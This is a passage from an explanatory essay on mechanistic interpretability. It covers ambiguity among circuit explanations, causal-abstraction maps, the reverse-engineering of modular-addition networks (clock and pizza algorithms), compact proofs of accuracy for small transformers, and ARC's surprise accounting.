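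For example, one neuron in the first layer is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The neuron computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, if the line is below the middle level, and NOR if the line is above it. Someone who could use three levels would say that the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, and wouldn't have to choose a line. The circuit's other hidden neurons also have three levels, so all 24 readings are simplified versions of one slightly longer account.

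This doesn't remove the ambiguity about circuits, since that network had 59 working circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of this ambiguity. A network copies its input X into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if either A or B is deleted, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce its behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because {A} and {B} are equally small and play identical roles. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, and someone who believed that only B mattered would predict 0. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly under every such change. Someone who said that A carries the input to the output would still be right, unless they added that only A does.

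It is less clear how to find the right changes in a large network, where one pathway may take over from another only in some contexts. The ambiguity also does not shrink as the networks grow. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The larger counts of readings are underestimates, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

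Networks that had to compute several gates at once, however, had fewer explanations, and the number fell as gates were added, up to about four. A network with three neurons per layer and one easy task has a lot of spare capacity, which probably causes much of the ambiguity. A language model has far more to compute, but it also has far more neurons, and nobody can count its explanations by listing them.

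### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched concepts directly with groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between concepts and neurons can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. This holds under fairly weak conditions, at least for swaps that use activations from real inputs.

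The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that, at every layer, each possible output can result from some setting of the activations. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. The researchers argue that real networks come close to meeting the second and third conditions, although neither is guaranteed.

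The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. If each of the 1,000 inputs leaves a different pattern of activations, the map can be a table that lists every pattern next to its a, b and c. Anyone with the table can read off a + b from any pattern, whether or not the network ever added those two numbers. When a swap calls for S = 9 and c = 3, the table supplies some pattern that leads to the output 12, such as the one for (4, 5, 3). The swap succeeds, and a table built for b + c would succeed just as often. (The actual proof also has to make the map reversible.)

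Sutter and colleagues then tested maps that a computer could learn, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate step is to check whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It then answers B for the first order and A for the second.

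When the map was itself a neural network of up to eight layers, it reached 100 percent swap accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size, even though these models had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes a network that can do the task. When the map was restricted to rotations and similar linear functions, swap accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

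The untrained models do not check the order of the names. The map learned to do that, using information about the sentence that survives even in random activations. What it learned was narrow, since swap accuracy was low when the researchers tested it on names that had not appeared in its training. Complicated maps can also fail on familiar data. For one algorithm in a small network that compared pairs of objects, every map the researchers tried stayed near 50 percent accuracy, although the theorem implies that a perfect one should exist.

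The complexity of the map therefore has to count as part of the explanation, because a successful swap is evidence about the algorithm and the map together. For the untrained Pythia models, the algorithm fits in a sentence, but a reader can't use it to understand the activations without the map, which is another neural network that nobody has explained. The explanation is short and perfectly accurate if we count only the algorithm, but including the map makes it longer than a description of the original network and leaves us with two opaque networks instead of one.

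A rotation also takes many numbers to specify. A single direction in CWM's residual stream takes 6,144. But those numbers only specify which activations to read and how to add them up, and the network still does nearly all the computation.

### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues lean towards it when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, but say they cannot formally justify the intuition behind it. Other researchers have found small networks that store sequences non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps can miss real structure.

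A linear map can also let false explanations through. Suppose a network stores a, b and c separately and adds all three in its last step. A rotation can turn the coordinates a and b into two new ones, proportional to a + b and a − b. If we swap in a + b from (4, 5, 6) and leave everything else alone, the last step still produces 12. Every other swap works as well, if the last step adds whatever numbers it receives. The same method works for b + c. So "it adds a and b first" and "it adds b and c first" both pass with a linear map, although the network does neither. The swaps do show that the last step uses a and b only through their sum.

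*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects Sutter and colleagues' theorem with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that nearly any object performs nearly any computation if we may match physical states with computational states however we like. The paper accepts much of this argument. It says that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if a map gives complete control over the network's behaviour. But it adds that the algorithm may still be a poor explanation, because we usually want to predict what the network will do in situations we haven't tested.

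One of the paper's examples is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child does the last task by comparing the two answers, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too broad. The map for the untrained Pythia models fails a similar test because it stops working when the names change. An engineer might find this test the most useful of the restrictions, since it rules out the lookup table without assuming anything about how networks store concepts.

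However, new inputs cannot rule out every false account. A network that adds in one step will give the right sums for new numbers, and both false accounts of it will predict those same sums.

### Simplicity, composition and several correct answers

Gauderis and colleagues would choose between explanations by their length, and they count the map. They split the length of an explanation into two parts:

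L = L(representation) + L(interpretation)

The representation part is the cost of describing the network's components and how they connect. The interpretation part is the cost of translating those components into concepts that people have. Suppose that someone rewrites a network as a set of simpler components that compute the same thing. By their parsimony criterion, the rewriting gives a shorter explanation only if

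saving in L(representation) ≥ increase in L(interpretation)

They also require explanations to be compositional, so that a reader can derive the behaviour of the whole from descriptions of the parts and how they fit together.

Their requirement that one could rebuild each part from its description can rule out some explanations of the XOR circuit. Calling the first-layer neuron NAND merges its highest and middle levels, and calling it NOR merges its middle and lowest levels, so nobody could rebuild the neuron accurately from either description. If the allowed error is small enough, only the description with three levels passes. An explanation that covers every component would also have to mention the redundant ones.

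The weak part of the proposal is L(interpretation), which depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues offer no way to measure it directly. They suggest minimising the representation part instead, measured in a way that favours structures people tend to find easy, such as components with few connections. This relies on the hope that mathematically simple structures will also be simple for people. Length also can't decide between explanations that are equally short, such as A and B in the network with two copies.

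A third option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If people want an explanation to help them predict or control a model, any explanation that does so may be good enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a stricter version. Researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they measure error. Given those choices, there is a fact about which explanation fits the network best. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

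This is reasonable when the explanations differ in detail or purpose. It is less satisfactory when they imply different results from changing the model, as the accounts based on A alone and B alone do. At least one of them is then wrong, and reporting both amounts to saying that more experiments are needed. Researchers have also proposed rival algorithms for networks that do modular addition, and it matters there too which proposals conflict.

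*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, says it is still an open question whether researchers should expect a unique explanation. The answer matters in practice if companies submit explanations to regulators. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts could reasonably make differently, and concluded that evidence from circuits does not hold up when those choices change.

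### Abstractions mistaken for things

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) draw a harsher conclusion in *Reify This*, an essay responding to Pope Leo XIV's call for more interpretability research in a May 2026 encyclical. They accuse the field of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing. As evidence, they point out that researchers at different laboratories disagree about what a model's internal representations are and how to find them.

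Their main comparison is with IQ. Early psychologists used factor analysis, a method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few underlying variables, and took the main variable to be intelligence itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method produces a main variable for any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. They also quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything".

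The results on untrained networks support part of this charge. A method that finds a name-checking algorithm in random weights does what factor analysis does with the cat whiskers. Researchers also often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. Méloux and colleagues collected papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour without showing that there is only one.

But researchers can test for this kind of error by running the same method on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a dead fish whose brain scan once appeared to show reactions to photographs of people, reports three such comparisons. Probes trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, so this result looks like an artefact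 of the method. Probes that identified parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. Other probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Much of that information was already in the embeddings, but the result doesn't look like an artefact, because by the final layers the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on versions whose layers had random weights.

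The comparison with IQ also leaves out the swaps. No psychologist could transfer one person's general intelligence to someone else and check whether the test scores changed by the predicted amount. A researcher can do this with S, and the claim fails if the network outputs 11 instead of the predicted 12. S may still be an abstraction that several maps can locate, and the network may never compute it as a separate step. The fact that several explanations fit is a good reason to doubt a claim to have found the one true algorithm after testing a single candidate, but it gives much less reason to doubt that changing these activations in this way will turn a 6 into a 12.

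## A network for modular addition, explained by trigonometry

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a third number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 50 plus 80 is 17, because 130 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 17. Clock times work the same way with a modulus of 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks learned. Their main network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights. It takes two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible inputs,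 and it learned to answer nearly all the rest correctly.

"It adds modulo 113" is a short explanation that is faithful to the finished network's behaviour, and the researchers knew it before training began. They wanted to know what steps the network takes to reach the answer.

### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as an angle, at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w is k × 360/113 degrees. At frequency 1, 50 has an angle of 159.3 degrees and 80 has an angle of 254.9 degrees. Their sum is 414.2 degrees, which is the same angle as 54.2 degrees because a full turn is 360 degrees. This is the angle of 17, the remainder when 50 + 80 is divided by 113.

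The embedding holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so adding two angles takes two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then scores every candidate answer c with another identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The scoring step is easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the network can store them as weights. Adding the angles is harder because it requires multiplying two numbers that both change with the input.

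The right answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less. At frequency 1, though, the neighbours 16 and 18 score 0.998, so a little noise in the activations could lead to a wrong answer. At frequency 40, which one of the researchers' other networks uses, 16 and 18 score about −0.61, but 65 and 82 score 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency produces the same 113 scores in a different order, so each has two wrong answers that nearly tie with the right one.

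Using several frequencies solves this, because the near-ties fall on different numbers. The main network uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add their cosines with equal weight, the right answer and some of its rivals score as follows:

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 and 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
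| 9 and 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 1 and 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 1 and 33 come closest, and they get only about half the score of 17. (The network itself weights the five frequencies somewhat unequally.)

### How well the formula fits

Nanda and colleagues found the angles by applying a Fourier transform to the network's embedding table. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had more than negligible strength in the table, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

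They then fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores, 113 for each input. With only five adjustable coefficients, the sum accounted for 95 percent of the variance, where 100 percent is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For 433 of the 512 neurons, an expression built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, accounted for more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the values of the expressions, the loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy did not change.

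The ablations gave the clearest results. Blocking the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines from the neurons to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the output scores lowered the loss by 70 percent. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, behaved the same way with three or four frequencies each.

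The network does slightly better when everything except the trigonometry is removed, so the explanation is not perfectly faithful. The intact network also does something that the formula doesn't describe. The effect is tiny, since the intact network already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998 percent. This extra part is probably left over from an earlier stage of training.

In that stage the network had memorised its training examples and failed on the others. It started to answer new questions correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and then it improved quickly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from throughout training, first with only the five frequencies and then without them. They found that the trigonometric algorithm had been growing since about pass 1,400, while accuracy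 on new questions stayed flat. The explanation helped them see something about the network that people could not have learned from its answers, but only in hindsight. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

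### The missing multiplication

According to the explanation, the network multiplies sines and cosines, but no part of a transformer simply multiplies two numbers. Attention comes close, because a head's output is a proportion times the information it copies, and here both depend on the input. In two of the four heads, the proportion rose and fell at a single frequency and the copied information contained the same frequency, so the output contained the required products, but only for frequencies 35 and 52. In the other two heads, the varying parts cancelled, and the heads only amplified the embeddings.

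The neurons therefore had to do the rest of the multiplying, although they only take weighted sums and replace negative results with zero (a function called ReLU). Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present in the neurons' activations, but not how the weighted sums and ReLU had produced them, so their description was not enough to rebuild the hidden layer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied what happens when attention cannot multiply. They fixed the attention to weight a and b equally, used a modulus of 59, and found a different algorithm, which they called the pizza. They called the earlier paper's algorithm the clock.

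The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. With our modulus of 113 and frequency 1, the midpoint of 50 and 80 lies in the direction 207.1 degrees, about two thirds of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 5 and 12 also add up to 17, and their midpoint lies at 27.1 degrees, which is exactly the opposite direction. All pairs with the answer 17 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The disc divides into thin slices, two for each answer. To find the right pair of slices, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and for that it needs only absolute values. ReLU can supply those, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

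|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is nearly zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which makes it hard for the network to determine which line the midpoint is on.

The difference between a and b should affect how far the right answer's score exceeds the others if a network uses the pizza, but not if it uses the clock. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy then fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variance in that network's scores, and the clock formula for 75 percent. The intact network avoids these failures by using several circles, each of which fails on different pairs.

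When the researchers gradually mixed learned attention back in, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks fit neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

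### The hidden layer as a sum of rectangles

Zhong and colleagues ran the hidden layer on every input and confirmed what it computes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer computes this in the networks with fixed attention.

Each neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ, an angle that shifts its cosine wave sideways. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neuron computes ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It then adds this to the score of each candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase on the way out is twice the phase on the way in, and the trained weights follow this rule closely. The phases of the neurons at each frequency are also spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is almost the same as computing an integral:

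∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over all phases from −π to π radians. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to approximately the area under the curve, which is the integral. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the sum was within 3 to 5 percent of the integral on average.

If a neuron squared its input instead of applying ReLU, an input of x + y would give x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product of x and y. ReLU has a similar effect because it also bends a straight line upward. No single neuron multiplies accurately, but the unwanted terms cancel across neurons with different phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even random phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar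 result for idealised networks that replace some or all of the cosines with square waves, which jump between two values. So the method doesn't depend on smooth curves.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the complete scores of their pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² (another measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons also carry a weak component at a second frequency, twice the main one. This component helps the right answer most when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with the same role but thought they mattered little. The correction makes the outputs of a pizza network look like those of a clock, so someone who compared only outputs with formulas would have picked the wrong algorithm.

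The integral does not describe every network. In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In those 100, the errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies. All 151 had fixed attention, so the result doesn't directly apply to the network that Nanda and colleagues started with.

### One algorithm or several

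*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

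In the table above, frequency 14 scores 1, 9, 25 and 33 almost as high as 17. These numbers are multiples of 8 apart, so frequency 14 roughly measures the remainder after division by 8. It can't do so exactly because 113 is prime. Other frequencies favor numbers at other spacings, and only the right answer scores high at every frequency. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern over a wide range of moduli.

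This description covers many more networks than the clock or the pizza does, including some with up to four layers, but it gives less detail about each. For example, knowing only that a network combines approximate remainders isn't enough to tell whether the difference between a and b affects its scores. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, while adding a layer or an embedding cuts the number to a handful. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

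In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers examined the neurons' inputs before ReLU in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one clock and one pizza. In both, the inputs for one frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" and that attention is only a weak source of multiplication.

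I think this goes a little too far, a defender of the clock might say, because the researchers' own measurements still show a difference.

One of Zhong and colleagues' tests checks whether small changes to a and to b affect the scores in the same way. On this test, networks with learned attention still differed strongly on average from those with fixed attention, although individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that respond directly to the sum, as they would in a clock. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two attention heads multiplied. The evidence best fits a mixture in which attention does a little of the multiplying and the hidden layer does most. The original formula for the output scores holds either way, but the original account of how the network computes them probably overstated attention's role.

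### Why the explanation is short, and what it missed

The short explanation depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task. Before pass 1,400, the main network had the same 227,000 weights, but it had memorised about 3,800 training examples, so an accurate explanation would have been mostly a list of those examples. Two networks of the same size can therefore need explanations of very different lengths, as we would expect from the argument from Kolmogorov complexity. The training program applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. This favoured the trigonometric algorithm, because it needs smaller weights than memorising the answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise.

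The network's design also affects how much of the embeddings' strength lies in a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that, with a modulus of 97, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5 percent of it in a transformer and about 75 percent in networks without attention.

The researchers also needed the right concepts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows this with networks that multiply modulo 113 instead of adding. Earlier researchers had applied the usual Fourier transform to such networks, found nearly all frequencies, and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 amounts to adding their exponents. When the embeddings are ordered by each number's exponent instead of by the number itself, only a few frequencies remain. The network turns out to add angles again, but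 this short explanation works only in terms of exponents.

For modular addition, the gap in explaining the hidden layer lasted almost two years, from January 2023 to December 2024. A co-author of an interactive introduction to grokking, announcing it in a forum post, was surprised that a working construction for the hidden layer "took so long to find", given how many people had studied the problem and how simple the networks are. In February 2026, He, Wang and colleagues still wrote in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier work did not fully explain how the neurons combine. They studied networks with no attention, using a modulus of 23, and described the neurons as voting, with the noise in their individual votes cancelling out. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* again described modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered".

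The tests from 2023 could not have exposed the gap, because they only checked whether the products of sines and cosines were present in the activations and whether the output depended on them. Both were true. A fit of 95 percent and a successful ablation are good evidence that a network carries out the steps in an explanation, but they do not show how it carries out each step.

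## Small networks whose explanations were turned into proofs

A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than the good fits and successful ablations reported for modular addition. A proof that a network gets at least 95 percent of its answers right has to cover every part of the network, either by checking all the cases or by assuming that the part behaves as badly as possible.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, using explanations of the networks to shorten the proofs. They measured each proof's length and tightness. Length is the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to complete the proof, and it should fall as the explanation compresses more of the computation. Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy, and it should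 rise as the explanation becomes more faithful. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight proof, but one that is very long and explains nothing. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no computation, but the guarantee is useless.

Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem is that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. A computer then does the calculation for one particular network. If the explanation behind the calculation is false, the number can be well below the true accuracy, but the guarantee still holds.

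### The largest of four numbers

The main task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run the networks on all of them and measure their accuracy exactly. Each network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part. Its residual stream was 32 numbers wide, and it had about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, each on less than 2.5 percent of the inputs. On average, the networks got 99.92 percent of all inputs right.

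The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number's attention score is about 1.24 higher than that of the number just below it, so after the softmax it gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, the head puts a little over three quarters of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49. The output weights then turn the attention-weighted blend into scores for the 64 possible answers, and each number mostly raises its own score. The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but one of those is the right answer in only about one sequence in 7,000.

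The order of the numbers also has a slight effect, as does the direct path, through which the last number influences the output without passing through the head. When the researchers removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

### From every input to a few million operations

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. The brute-force strategy runs every input, which by their estimate takes about 140 trillion operations.

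The next strategy uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted blend. Take the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30. The 12 and the 7 may both push the network towards some wrong answer, but together they can't push it harder than two copies of whichever is worse. So, roughly, if the network is right with two 12s and right with two 7s, it is also right with one of each. The computer therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 ways to choose these, and for each the computer assumes the least favourable order. The check takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. The researchers call this strategy the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

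Unlike the cubic proof, the other 100 strategies use the claim that larger numbers get more attention. They are called subcubic because they avoid looping over three numbers at once. For each possible largest number, the computer groups all the numbers that are at least a chosen gap below it and assumes that the head copies the most harmful member of the group. If a sequence contains a smaller number within that gap, the computer counts it as wrong, even if the network answers it correctly. With a gap of 3, for example, any sequence whose largest number is 50 counts as wrong if it also contains 49. The best-performing version of this basic approach needs about 2 million operations and guarantees accuracy of at least 70.2 percent.

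Without a trick for combining worst cases, that guarantee drops by about half, to 34.9 percent. Suppose the number 5 adds 10 to a score through one part of the network and subtracts 10 through another, while the number 6 does the reverse. The total is zero for both numbers, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives −20. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average effect of each number from one part to the other before they look for worst cases.

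Other strategies also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. If the explanation is right, the rows should be almost the same, and one could rebuild the 4,096 entries from two lists of 64 numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns. A table that can be rebuilt this way has rank one. The real tables are very close to rank one, since their strongest component is on average about 620 times as large as the next.

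| Proof strategy | Operations | Time by hand, at one per second | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 4.5 million years | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 13 months | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 24 days | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 49 days | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 24 days | 61.0% |
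| The same, with the cheapest error bounds | 2 million | 24 days | 28.3% |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The last three strategies save little or nothing on a network this small, and would only pay off in part of the calculation as networks grow. Gross and colleagues found no shorter way to handle the copying, so the computer still has to multiply out those matrices in full. (The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although real computers round their results.)

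To understand a network that picks the largest of four numbers, a reader needs to follow only the explanation and the theorem, and can leave the arithmetic to a computer. This is more useful than Lipton's test, in which a person has to step through the whole calculation, because nobody would do even 24 days of arithmetic to understand such a simple network.

### What the guarantee measures

The strategies that use more of the explanation give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. These strategies shorten the proof by replacing more of the network with a simplified version, which weakens the guarantee unless the network is exactly that simple. A weaker guarantee is therefore not necessarily evidence against the explanation.

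Proofs have to be the same length for a comparison to show the effect of faithfulness, so the researchers applied the same proof strategies to all 151 networks. The guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention tables were closer to rank one. For one group of strategies, closeness to rank one accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness. A tighter guarantee is therefore some evidence of a more faithful explanation, but much of the variation has other causes.

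Similar comparisons can help researchers choose between rival explanations, which was difficult for the XOR networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learned operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds on accuracy than earlier explanations of the same task. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way, regardless of how researchers found them.

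The proofs can also cover far more inputs than anyone could run. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, a task with about 10^36 possible inputs. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent. Random sampling estimated the true accuracy at 99.5 percent, so sampling is better for someone who wants only the average. But the proof divides the inputs into groups and bounds the accuracy on each one, so a user can tell which inputs the guarantee covers. A random sample gives only an estimate of how common the failures are.

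### Structureless error

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. When they subtract the simple pattern from a network's weights, small irregular numbers remain. These numbers barely affect the network's answers, but a proof has to either include a calculation of how they combine or assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

Suppose a network has layers of 100 neurons, and each neuron multiplies each of the 100 values from the layer below by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If every value starts with an error of size 0.1, each neuron in the next layer adds up 100 errors of size 0.01. If these errors all have the same sign, the total is 1. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the typical total is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The worst case grows tenfold with each layer, so after four layers it is 1,000, while the typical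 error is still 0.1.

Something similar happened in the real networks. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. In the network the researchers examined most closely, the leftovers changed the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. Each step up in number adds about 7 to the score, so an error of 1.85 is fairly harmless. But finding the 1.85 figure requires multiplying the four matrices together, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid. A bound based on the strongest component of each matrix came to 43. Another method, which avoids this multiplication, gave 97, and a cruder measure of the matrices' sizes gave 2,732.

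With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that a number about 14 below the largest gets as much attention as the largest. This is why the guarantee in the last row of the table is so low, even though the network and its explanation are the same as in the rows above.

Gross and colleagues argue that the difficulties in writing short proofs are really difficulties in understanding networks. This is only partly convincing, because they also speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. In that case, there may be nothing more to understand. A tight bound is more informative than a loose one, because a loose bound can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or just that the weights contain noise, and the guarantee alone doesn't show which.

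### Estimating instead of proving

The paper suggests replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, had already been working on this. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, says that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long term because proof is too strict a standard.

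ARC compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but almost everyone expects it, because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than the others. A heuristic explanation similarly assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, and gives a best estimate on that basis. If someone later finds more structure, the estimate changes. Gabriel Wu, an ARC researcher, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It resembles the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates of the network's accuracy are much closer to the true value than the proven guarantees are.

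To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC proposes surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, so one can add them, whereas the length and tightness of a proof have different units. ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Explaining that the last gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total is about 107. A fuller explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of the two is always true and the OR gate always outputs TRUE. This explanation takes 23 bits and leaves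 no surprise.

If a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total than a list of the facts, and ARC would accept the list. Similarly, in Kolmogorov complexity, a random table usually has no description much shorter than the table itself.

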